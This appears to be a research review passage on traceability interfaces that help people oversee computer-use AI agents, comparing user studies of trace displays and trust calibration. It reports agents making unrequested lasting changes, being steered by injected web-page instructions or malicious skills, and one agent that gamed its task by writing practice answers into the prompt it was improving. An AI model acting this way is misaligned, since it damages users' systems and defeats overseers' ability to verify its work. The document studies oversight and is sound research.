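# Whether Traceability Interfaces for AI Agents Improve Anomaly Detection and Calibrate Trust

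## Agent traces, anomalies and calibrated trust

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person by operating software, files, a web browser or a command line. People often give such an agent a task and come back when it has finished, so they don't see much of its work. A traceability interface is a display that helps them reconstruct and judge that work. Its designers hope it will help people catch the agent's mistakes and trust the agent about as much as it deserves, and researchers have begun to test this with users.

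In one test scenario from *What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026), a user asks an agent to "get this Python project running". The agent succeeds, but along the way it installs some software packages globally, meaning for the whole machine rather than just this project. It also edits .bashrc, a settings file that the command shell reads when the user opens a new terminal. Both changes might be useful, but a global package can break another project that needs an older version, and the .bashrc edit keeps taking effect long after the task is finished. A user who sees only a working project has no reason to look for either change.

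The trace is whatever record of an agent's run a reader can access afterwards. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) use the word for what current systems show their users: the planned steps, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries, citations and screenshots. It matters which parts the agent wrote. The software around the agent automatically records each tool call, in order, in the action log, but the agent itself writes the self-report, the closing message telling the user what it did.

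In the Python case, the log would contain the edit to .bashrc, while the self-report might mention only that the project now runs. Such gaps are normal. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two records across thousands of real sessions with coding agents and found that self-reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary doesn't need to list every file the agent opened, but the agent chooses what to leave out, and the reader cannot tell from the summary whether the omitted actions were routine. A traceability interface works from the fuller log. It might pull out the .bashrc edit and list it under changes that are still in place, as Peng and Li's prototype AgentTrace does.

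### Four kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is an agent action or result that is wrong, risky, unrequested or unexpected, given what the user asked for. These problems can look very different to a reader, and a display that exposes one kind may not reveal another, so it helps to sort them by what a person needs to notice them.

To notice a wrong result, a person needs to see the result itself and know what a right one would look like. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, an interface for overseeing an agent that browses the web and runs code. One task was to put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The text on the screen reported that three items had been added. The participant believed this, but the cart held two. Rereading the text would not have revealed the error, but checking the cart would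 have.

A silent assumption is harder to catch, because the person has to know there was a choice to make. The same participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two people caught that, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A dollar total looks the same whether the agent looked up the price or guessed it. Each step in the log may be reasonable, and the reader has no list of the points where the agent could have chosen differently.

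The edit to the .bashrc file is an unrequested side effect, a change that the task did not call for or that outlasts it. Checking the result may make things worse, since the project runs and the user feels reassured. In another of Peng and Li's scenarios, the agent completes its task but leaves behind an open network port, a configuration file and a background process or scheduled task. To notice these, a person needs a comparison of the machine before and after, and some idea of what the task required. Many people know only some of the places to look. Several of the users and practitioners whom Peng and Li interviewed recognized that an agent might touch documents or passwords for online services, but overlooked shell settings and programs that keep running.

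A third party can also steer an agent's actions. An agent reads web pages, emails and documents as it works, and current systems cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from other text in that material. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a web page for an agent to read. Add-ons create a similar risk. On the agent platform OpenClaw, a "skill" is a bundle that extends what the agent can do, and its setup steps may bring in code that the user never considered. To notice this steering, a person needs provenance, a record of what led to each action, because the command that installs a package looks the same in the log whether it resulted from the user's request or a stranger's web page.

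An action can belong to more than one of these kinds. If a malicious skill prompted the edit to .bashrc, the edit is both a side effect and a steered action, and a person might notice it as either. Sometimes it is also unclear whether there is an anomaly at all. A participant who had asked Magentic-UI for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site noticed that it had returned five out of six, and thought that was "probably good enough". Researchers who want to count the anomalies people find often avoid this ambiguity by planting their own, called seeded anomalies, so that they know what there is to find.

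### Detection rates and false alarms

A researcher with an answer key can calculate two rates for each reader of a trace. The detection rate is the share of real anomalies the reader flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound actions the reader flags. Suppose five people read the same trace of 100 actions, of which 10 are anomalies and 90 are sound.

| Reader | Anomalies flagged (of 10) | Sound actions flagged (of 90) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
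|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Flags half the actions at random | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% |
| Careful reader | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% |
| Wary reader | 9 | 18 | 90% | 20% |

How well a reader can tell bad actions from sound ones is measured by the difference between the rates at which they flag each. The reader who flags everything finds every anomaly, and so has the best detection rate of the five, but their flags are worthless because they are as likely to flag a sound action as a bad one. The same is true of the reader who flags at random.

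Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, makes this more exact. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, set out its terms. A flagged anomaly is a hit and an unflagged one a miss; a flagged sound action is a false alarm and an unflagged one a correct rejection. The theory assumes that each action presents the reader with some amount of evidence that something is wrong, more on average for anomalies than for sound actions, though the two ranges overlap. The reader sets a criterion somewhere along that scale and flags whatever exceeds it. The distance between the two averages, written d′, measures the reader's sensitivity. If both ranges follow bell curves of equal width, then

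d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For the careful reader this gives 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. For anyone whose two rates are equal it gives zero. (At exactly 100% the formula breaks down, because z becomes infinite, but a person who flags 99% of both kinds also scores zero.)

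The wary reader's figure is 1.28 − (−0.84), again about 2.1, so the wary reader is no better than the careful one at telling anomalies from sound actions. The wary reader has set a lower criterion, which produces one more hit and nine more false alarms. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this distinction to people who oversee AI and call the two quantities sensitivity and response bias.

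A traceability interface that marks a third of the agent's steps in warning colours could make people more suspicious in general. They would then detect more anomalies even if they were no better at telling them from normal steps, and a researcher who counted only detected anomalies would see an improvement. The added suspicion might still be useful if a false alarm wastes ten seconds and a miss breaks a machine, since a lower threshold for reporting anomalies is then sensible. But the researcher also needs the false alarm rate to know whether people discriminate better or just report more anomalies.

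False alarms are a bigger problem when anomalies are rare. In a run of 100 actions with a single anomaly, the careful reader would still raise about ten false alarms and catch at most one real anomaly. Most agent runs are presumably closer to this example than to the table, and a person who has checked ten harmless flags may well stop checking them.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

Most of the research on trust in machines grew out of work on autopilots, ships and factory controls. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions hold in the Python case, because the user does not know what the agent will do and the agent acts on the user's machine.

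Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. They illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

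Trust needs more than the right overall level, and Lee and See add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so someone who trusts a poor agent and an excellent one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust is tied to particular functions or moments. If an agent is very reliable at installing packages inside a project folder but unreliable whenever it touches system settings, a user who trusts it moderately for everything may be right on average and wrong about each job. A trace could plausibly help most with specificity, since it breaks the work into parts that a person can judge one at a time.

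Reliance is what a person does with the agent's work. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, because other things besides trust affect reliance. An operator may trust a system fully but have no time to switch it on. A user may also doubt an agent but accept its work because checking would take longer than the task was worth. Accepting an agent's work when it is wrong is overreliance, regardless of how the person felt about the agent.

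*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust and notes that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance. A 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, described in the review, shows why the distinction matters. Information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

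A third concept, confidence in one's own judgement, is easy to mistake for trust on a questionnaire. Lee and See list the operator's self-confidence among the separate influences on behaviour. Studies of agent traces usually measure something narrower, which is how sure a person is of their verdict on a piece of the agent's work. A user who is very sure that the agent botched an installation has high confidence in that verdict but low trust in the agent. A user who scrolls through a long trace and finds nothing may become more confident without becoming a better judge. If a researcher asks "how confident are you?" and reports the answers as trust, the answers could reflect either trust in the agent or confidence in one's own judgement.

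### From seeing more to trusting rightly

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must enable their human overseers to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" through monitoring, and to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output (European Commission, *Article 14*). According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems covered by Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

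The argument that a better display can give people this ability has four steps. People see more of what the agent did, so they understand more of it, so they find more of the anomalies, and so they come to trust the agent where it is reliable and doubt it where it is not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the monitoring part similarly. It defines an overseer's task as detecting signals, which succeeds only if the relevant information is available, the overseer notices it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. The paper puts noticing before interpreting, but with an agent's trace each probably depends on the other, because a person who has never heard of .bashrc will not stop at the line that mentions it.

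Each step can fail even when the others succeed, so an improvement at one does not prove an improvement at the next. For example, Gaube and colleagues warn that transparency does not guarantee understanding. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, most participants found parts of Magentic-UI's full trace frustratingly verbose or repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

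People can also understand what an agent did and still miss its errors. In a second study by the same team, people reviewed finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was right. Several accepted wrong answers because the agent had approached the task sensibly. One of them wrote, "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps may well have been logical, but a sensible plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out.

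People can also notice a problem without adjusting how much they rely on the agent. During the aquarium task, one participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Lee and See had cautioned two decades earlier that making information available would not ensure appropriate trust. Confidence can also change when performance hardly does. In a third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned interface. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but the decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

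## The view that traces let users judge what an agent did

Peng and Li argue that people misjudge computer-use agents largely because they have no evidence of what the agents did. Without it, people have to rely on how popular the software is, how polished it looks or what a friend thinks of it. A readable account of the run would let them judge the agent by its actions. To make this case, Peng and Li interviewed 16 people, designed AgentTrace based on the interviews, and tested a mock-up of it on 12 others.

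Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes tasks through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It came out in November 2025. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 it had more than 370,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough sign of popularity.

### What people knew about their agents

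The interviewees ranged from people with little technical background to developers who had deployed agents. Some had used OpenClaw or a similar agent, and others had only read about it or considered using it. Fourteen of the 16 had come to such agents through urgency, pressure or social influence. One, who had been afraid of being left behind, said, "I did not start from asking whether it was safe." Less technical interviewees often planned to have a friend or a paid installer set the agent up, and some would trust that person's opinion over their own inspection.

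Most interviewees knew that an OpenClaw skill could be dangerous, but 12 of the 16 lacked a concrete idea of what a skill could do. One interviewee did not know whether to imagine "an extension, a script, or just a smarter prompt".

OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation defines skills as text files of instructions that teach the agent how and when to use its tools. A skill can also include supporting scripts, and the documentation advises users to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code". Even a text-only skill calls for some caution because the agent reading it can run commands.

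Interviewees also underestimated how far an agent would go on its own. Some had assumed it would ask before each meaningful action, and realised only during the interview that it might take many steps after a single instruction. One interviewee had heard that people should run agents in Docker or a sandbox, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine, but could not explain what this safeguard would protect against.

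Many also worried that uninstalling the agent would leave behind packages, saved passwords, changed settings and programs running in the background. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* instructions suggest that this worry was reasonable. The uninstall prompt preselects only the Gateway service, which runs in the background. To remove the stored data, the workspace and the app as well, the user has to select them or use an option that covers all four. The user also has to remove the command-line program separately, and may need to delete some lines from their shell profile.

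These steps all concern OpenClaw's own files and do not undo what the agent changed while working. Someone who followed them correctly after the Python task would still have the global packages and the edited .bashrc.

### Why warnings beforehand are not enough

Many agents already ask permission before some actions, but the interviewees also wanted an account afterwards. "I want to know afterward exactly what it did," said one, who also wanted to know whether anything needed undoing. They differed over what the account should contain. One wanted to know what had led to each change, because otherwise they couldn't tell intentional changes from odd ones. Another cared most about which changes were still in place. A third feared one big mistake less than many small changes that would leave the computer behaving differently for no apparent reason.

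There is also a technical reason to want traces. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, and they point out that a permission prompt shows the command an agent is about to run but may reveal little about its effects. For example, a user might approve an ordinary build command for a project that contains a malicious component, and the build then reads a private key and changes the shell settings. The agent may not notice either. In most of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing were wrong.

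Before the interviews, Peng and Li collected incident reports, security advisories, tutorials and news stories about OpenClaw, and sorted the risks into five stages, from first hearing about an agent to trying to remove it. A user gives the agent authority at several of these stages, for instance by installing a skill, connecting a browser profile or accepting a broad default setting. A warning about one command does not show all these earlier choices together, but a record of the run can at least show what the agent did with the authority it had.

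The interviews are weaker as evidence of how much people want such a record. Peng and Li showed interviewees rough mock-ups of a timeline, a list of modified resources, a permission history and a summary of lasting changes, and asked which were most useful. This may have encouraged people to want them.

Ma and colleagues found a similar preference among people no researcher had prompted. They used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about using OpenClaw, then read samples themselves. The users who wrote about reviewing the agent's work objected to having to answer the agent mid-run, but did not mind looking at the work. One complained that a Mac Mini kept requesting permission for things the user had already asked it to do. Another had switched to a display that showed the agent's tool calls and reasoning, and called it "a huge sanity saver".

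Ma and colleagues use such posts to distinguish a request, which the user must answer while the agent works, from a record, which the user can check later. They base this distinction on 40 excerpts. Reviewing or approving the agent's work was the main subject of only about 6% of the posts that described an outcome. Users wrote far more often about whether the agent worked reliably and what it cost.

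### The five record types in AgentTrace

AgentTrace breaks a run into small linked records. Peng and Li define five types of record, which the table applies to the .bashrc edit from the Python project. The cause and the approval details in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Record type | What it holds | For the .bashrc edit |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One operation, with its type, place in the order and status | Edited a configuration file, after installing packages; succeeded |
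| Resource | Something the agent touched | The .bashrc file, outside the project folder |
| Authority | The conditions under which the agent acted | Shell tool, directly on the user's machine, under the user's account, with no separate approval |
| Trigger | What led to the action | An error message saying that the shell could not find a program |
| Persistence delta | A change that remains afterwards | A new line that affects every terminal the user opens |

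An action is a single operation, such as reading a file, running a command, installing a package or opening a port. Ordinary logs already record much of this information. The other four types add information that users would otherwise have to infer from the list of operations, and they closely match what the interviewees said they did not know.

Resources include files and folders, but also passwords, browser data, packages, web domains and environment variables, which are named settings that programs read.

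An authority record shows which tool the agent used, which account it acted under and whether it ran in an isolated environment. It also shows whether the action came from an imported skill and whether it needed approval. Interviewees often confused what an agent could do in principle with what it was allowed to do in a particular session, and the record covers the latter.

The trigger might be the user's request, a setup step in a skill, a tool's output, a web page, something the agent retrieved from memory, or a step in its own plan.

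A persistence delta is the lasting difference an action makes to a system's state. Many actions, such as reading a file, have none. An ordinary log lists these actions alongside lasting edits, one line each, so users have to recognise the edits themselves. A separate record of what persists makes it possible to extract the lasting changes for them.

### The Python project in five views

The interface has five views of these records. A user who had asked for a working Python project could begin with the task timeline, which groups many small operations into a short sequence of named steps, such as "inspect project", "install dependencies" and "modify local configuration". The timeline can highlight riskier steps, including changes to shell settings and global installations. The user could then expand "modify local configuration" and find the edit to .bashrc.

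The resource touch map groups what the agent touched by type or sensitivity and leaves out the order of events. For this task, most entries would be files in the project folder, as the user would expect, but the .bashrc file and the global packages lie outside it. The user can see from the map that the agent acted outside the project, even without knowing which commands have effects elsewhere.

The permission and authority history shows the conditions under which each major step happened. In this example, the agent changed .bashrc directly on the user's machine without asking first. A user who had expected it to ask before changing any settings would discover the mistake here. The history would also show if a third-party skill had made the change.

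The action provenance inspector links a step to its most relevant trigger. In this example, the agent had installed a program, received an error because the shell could not find it, and edited .bashrc to fix this. A user might consider that edit reasonable, but it would deserve much more suspicion if the trigger had been an instruction on an unfamiliar web page. Peng and Li want the inspector to give users enough information to understand a step or become suspicious of it, but they do not expect it to settle every question about cause.

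The persistent change summary lists only changes that are likely to outlast the task, in this case the global packages, the changed environment variables and the .bashrc edit. Each entry has a short explanation of why the change matters and, where appropriate, a suggestion to inspect it or reverse it later. The user might keep the packages but remove the line from .bashrc. The list would also help someone who later uninstalls the agent, because it shows which changes would remain.

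Users do not have to open all five views or follow this order. Peng and Li expect them to get an overview from the timeline and then turn to whichever view addresses their concern.

The tested version was a mock-up that displayed prepared events modelled on real agent traces. A working version that runs alongside a user's agent would need the agent's action log, a way to detect changes to files, packages and settings, and information about skills, approvals and triggers.

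### What participants could do with AgentTrace

Peng and Li recruited 12 new participants with varying technical experience, all of whom had used tools based on language models. Each inspected three finished runs: the Python project, the service task that left a port open, and a run in which the agent installed a third-party skill to connect to an external service. That skill brought in outside downloads and gave the agent abilities the task didn't need.

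Participants saw the runs in two forms, AgentTrace and a chat-style summary with a simplified text log. Peng and Li varied the order of the interfaces and the runs between participants. After inspecting a run, participants answered factual questions about it, picked out actions that seemed risky or unnecessary, and explained what they would check or undo. They also rated their own understanding, control, confidence and trust. A session took 30 to 45 minutes.

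| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Recovery-planning score, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Perceived understanding, out of 7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Perceived control, out of 7 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Calibrated trust judgment, out of 7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

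All seven differences were statistically significant. With the summary and log, participants usually understood that the task had succeeded but had trouble working out what else had happened. AgentTrace helped most with questions about changed configuration files, resources outside the task and changes that remained afterwards.

Participants detected an average of 42% of the five planted actions with the summary and log, and 76% with AgentTrace. These rates do not account for false alarms. With the summary and log, participants often noticed obvious actions such as a package installation, but they were more likely to miss shell edits, open ports and programs that kept running, which the simplified text made easy to overlook. The improvement with AgentTrace was greatest when the risky action was part of an otherwise successful job.

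Recovery planning is the measure closest to what the interviewees had asked for. After reading the summary and log, participants tended to offer vague plans, such as uninstalling the agent or removing the files, which would not reliably reverse an edit to .bashrc. With AgentTrace, they more often named the specific shell files, packages, ports or scheduled tasks they would check. Being able to name these shows that a person understood the run well enough to act on it, which is stronger evidence of understanding than their own rating of it.

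The features participants most often named as useful were the timeline, which helped them follow the order of events; the persistent change summary, which helped them think about what the agent had left behind; and the permission history, which showed whether the agent had acted with broad or unexpected authority. Peng and Li also credit the resource touch map with helping people plan a recovery.

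Some participants found the provenance inspector hard to use when the user's intention, a skill's setup step and the agent's own follow-on plan differed only subtly. This is a problem for the design because interviewees had asked to know why each change happened, and people need provenance to notice steered actions. Peng and Li suggest clearer explanations or a simpler visual presentation.

### Similar results from other interfaces

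Three other user studies from 2026 also found that people understood runs better when an interface organised the trace. The most closely matched comparison was in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), which compared its interface with Hermes Dashboard, the native viewer for the Hermes agent. Both interfaces offered the same categories of information, including messages, tool calls, timings, files and terminal output, but arranged it differently. For example, AgentGUI had a chart of how long the agent spent on something, while dashboard users had to work this out from the times on individual messages.

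Eight participants each read two traces, one in each interface. In one trace the agent had trained a neural network to classify medical images, and in the other it had tried to improve a prompt for answering medical exam questions. Participants then answered 14 or 15 questions about each trace. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

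Zhao and colleagues tested these results by subtracting each person's figure for the dashboard from their figure for AgentGUI. If the interface had no effect, each of the eight differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. It was 0.023, or 6 in 256, for time per question, and 0.008, or 2 in 256, for questions about how the agent had spent its time. The second value is the smallest possible with eight people and means that all eight were faster with AgentGUI.

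Accuracy also improved, from an average of 80% with the dashboard to 93% (p = 0.031), so there was no sign that people had become faster by being careless. One participant scored only 50% with the dashboard. The other seven averaged about 84%, so the typical improvement was probably smaller than the overall averages suggest.

The questions mainly tested whether participants could look up information, which is easier than noticing that something is wrong. One trace contained a clear anomaly. The agent had violated its instructions by writing the answers to its practice questions into the prompt it was supposed to improve. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. The study did not measure whether participants would have spotted this without being asked about it.

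Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *From Watching to Steering*. Their interface, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and marks failed steps in red. Before designing it, they interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who questioned whether agents' summaries of their own work were reliable. These users preferred a display based on actions they could verify.

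Yan and colleagues then gave 20 people ten traces from real coding sessions, with one multiple-choice question about each. Each question was about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Every participant saw five traces in VibeTrace and five in the usual text log of OpenCode, the coding agent that VibeTrace extends. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% of the questions correctly and took 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the log.

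A red mark is most helpful when a step has failed. The .bashrc edit succeeded, so a display that highlighted only failures would not have drawn attention to it. Failed steps also vary in importance, as one of eight experienced users found when he tried VibeTrace on a task of his own. He had asked an agent to compare two design techniques and present the results as a web page. Three steps were marked red. The first had hit a search tool's usage limit, which turned out not to matter because later searches worked. The other two failed because the agent lacked the tool it needed to write files, so it never produced the page. The marks showed him where to look, but he had to read the details to learn which failures were important.

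The eight users generally began with the conversation, used the overview to find the part that interested them and opened the details there, rather than reading traces from start to finish. Peng and Li intended AgentTrace to be used in much the same way. Some users inspected the trace often to feel in control, while others mostly cared about the final result and left the intermediate steps to the agent.

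Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested 20 people, half of them in non-technical jobs such as product management and design. With raw traces, technical participants correctly identified the cause of an agent's failure 42% of the time, and non-technical participants 18%. With a diagram, a written explanation and recommended fixes, the figures were 89% and 76%. However, the explanation stated the cause, so much of the gain may have come from participants reading the answer instead of finding it themselves.

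### Successful and acceptable execution

None of these three studies measured whether trust in the agent became better calibrated, so Peng and Li rely on their own evidence for that claim. Their argument begins with the interviewees, few of whom said they would regularly read a skill's code. One interviewee would assume that a popular skill with a well-made tutorial was reasonably safe unless something looked obviously wrong. But a popular skill can do something unwelcome on a particular computer. Trust based on popularity would be the same after a good run and a bad one, whereas a trace gives the user some basis for telling them apart.

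Peng and Li found some support for this in what participants said after using AgentTrace. Participants said the interface helped them separate successful execution from acceptable execution, though they did not describe the agent as safe in general. In the Python example, the run is successful if the project works, but it is acceptable only if the user is also content with the global packages and the change to .bashrc. "With the summary view, I just knew the task worked," one participant said, but with AgentTrace the same person could tell what to worry about.

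Peng and Li call the trust calibrated because participants described becoming better at recognising when the agent had crossed a line. An interface that only reassured people would have made them trust the agent more in every run, including those in which it had gone too far. If participants were right about themselves, their trust came to depend more on particular parts of the agent's work, which Lee and See call specificity. The increase from 3.3 to 5.2 in "calibrated trust judgment" is also based on participants' own ratings.

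## The view that traces raise confidence more than accuracy

People can feel that they are judging an agent's work better when they are not. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found signs of this in their three studies of Magentic-UI. They argue that listing and summarising an agent's steps, as many current systems do, does not help users verify the work well enough and creates "an illusion of accountability".

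*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype for studying how people oversee agents. All six researchers who ran the three studies had also worked on the prototype, so they were criticizing their own design. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

### Small errors in long traces

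In the first study, participants used the agent live and ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people check an agent while their attention is divided. The screen showed the browser as the agent used it, beside the written trace, and participants could click an action to see its screenshot.

They therefore had plenty of evidence, yet 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine attempts, and collecting tuna appetizers from a recipe site went wrong in five of ten. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. To catch the error, a reader would have had to notice that the agent had not scrolled, because nothing in the list of recipes it returned showed that any were missing.

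The aquarium task went wrong most often, although the calculation itself is easy. For a family that visits four times in a year:

saving = 4 × (price of one day's tickets) − (price of the annual passes)

The hard part is finding the right prices. If the agent guesses a youth ticket price that is $5 too low, the saving is $20 too low, and nothing about the total looks odd. Even the three participants who noticed that the agent had guessed this price did not find the correct answer.

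The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this and disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price. None of these is obviously wrong, so the request had no single right answer until the user chose a price.

Residents of Washington State had to tick a box on the aquarium's website to get the resident price. The agent consistently left it unticked and used the price for non-residents. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which listed all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. Leaving a box unticked is not an action, so it does not appear in a list of actions. The two participants who noticed the assumption asked for resident prices, but Magentic-UI failed to provide them.

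The researchers did not count this assumption as an error, because they marked the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else. They would have recorded more failures under a stricter standard.

Many participants focused on the final result and opened the trace only if something looked wrong. One said, "I can click into it if I see signs of inaccuracy". This saves a lot of reading and works when an error makes the result look strange, but not when the error is a plausible dollar amount. Several other participants doubted the agent's approach to a task but decided not to check.

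The study had no comparison group without a trace, so it cannot show whether the trace helped or hurt. Participants were also new to Magentic-UI and had three tasks to follow. But most of them said they would want to do other things while an agent worked, so the divided attention was probably realistic.

### The "reasonable" process

Because participants had found the full trace too long, the team designed three shorter displays and compared them in a second study. Eight of its 12 participants had also taken part in the first.

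The Flowchart display showed the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order. The Citation display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that the reader could click to see the evidence. The Specification display listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had completed, and then the assumptions behind the answer. For the aquarium question, one assumption would be that the family lives outside Washington State. This display largely left out the order of events.

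All three displays linked to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and participants could still open the full trace. The researchers prepared the displays by hand, which let them test the designs before building software to produce them. The displays were based on the agent's account even where it was false, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the Specification display showed a tick.

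Participants imagined returning to a finished task and decided whether the answer was correct. They could reply yes, no, or that they had too little information to confirm it. Each display came with three tasks, two of which had wrong answers.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 390 seconds |
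| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

Participants did worst on wrong answers with the Flowchart, the display that most emphasised the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed sensible. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote, adding that they could have followed a similar one themselves.

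One of the Flowchart tasks shows why this reasoning is risky. The agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that had high ratings on TripAdvisor and that at least three people with children had recommended. It returned two hikes, only one of which was among the four correct answers. A flowchart in which the agent finds hikes and looks up their reviews would look much the same whether the agent read those reviews well or badly.

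The process can still expose a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. Another said the Flowchart was not enough to find errors unless one of the steps rested on a wrong overall assumption. An overview of the process is therefore better for finding a bad plan than for finding mistakes in carrying out a good one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of people working with agents that plan before acting, similarly warns about "convincingly wrong" outcomes.

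Some participants also accepted an answer because evidence was present. One who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others missed important information, for instance by not opening every screenshot when several supported the same point.

Experiments on AI systems that display their reasoning have found something similar. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information, but they still agreed with it 81.7% of the time when they saw a long account of its reasoning, compared with 77.3% when they saw none. A brief account raised agreement to 81.3%, so the extra detail made little difference. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants saw flawed reasoning, and their trust depended mainly on whether they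 agreed with the AI's conclusion. Those who missed the flaws could still report high trust.

The differences between the three displays are less certain than they appear from the percentages, because each display had its own tasks. One wrong answer in the Specification display was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offered fitness classes before 7am. Someone who knows the area might have doubted this straight away. One of the Flowchart errors was a link to the wrong dog genome files, which few people would recognise as wrong on sight. The researchers also marked the displays differently, accepting "insufficient information" as a correct response to both wrong answers in the Citation display, but to only one of the two in each of the others.

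The Specification display may also have helped partly by being hard to follow. Participants spent about a third longer on each task with it than with the other displays. They went back to the full trace eight times with it, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for Citation. One participant found the display confusing and said, "I mainly had to go check the whole trajectory myself". The researchers suggest that separating people from the process might encourage them to think harder.

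Participants' preferences suggest the same tension. On average, they ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last by general preference. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how useful they would be for checking put the full trace first because of its detail.

### More confidence in wrong answers

The third study was the most controlled. The team built a new interface around the Specification display and compared it with a close copy of the original Magentic-UI trace. The new interface kept the full trace and added the lists of requirements and assumptions below it. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it.

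Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. In one, the agent had named a single member of Apple's board when the correct answer had three. In another, it had calculated a saving of $195 on museum passes instead of $265. The researchers varied which tasks appeared with which interface, so neither interface could benefit from an easier set of tasks, as one could have in the second study. Participants had about five minutes per answer and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

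| Measure | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
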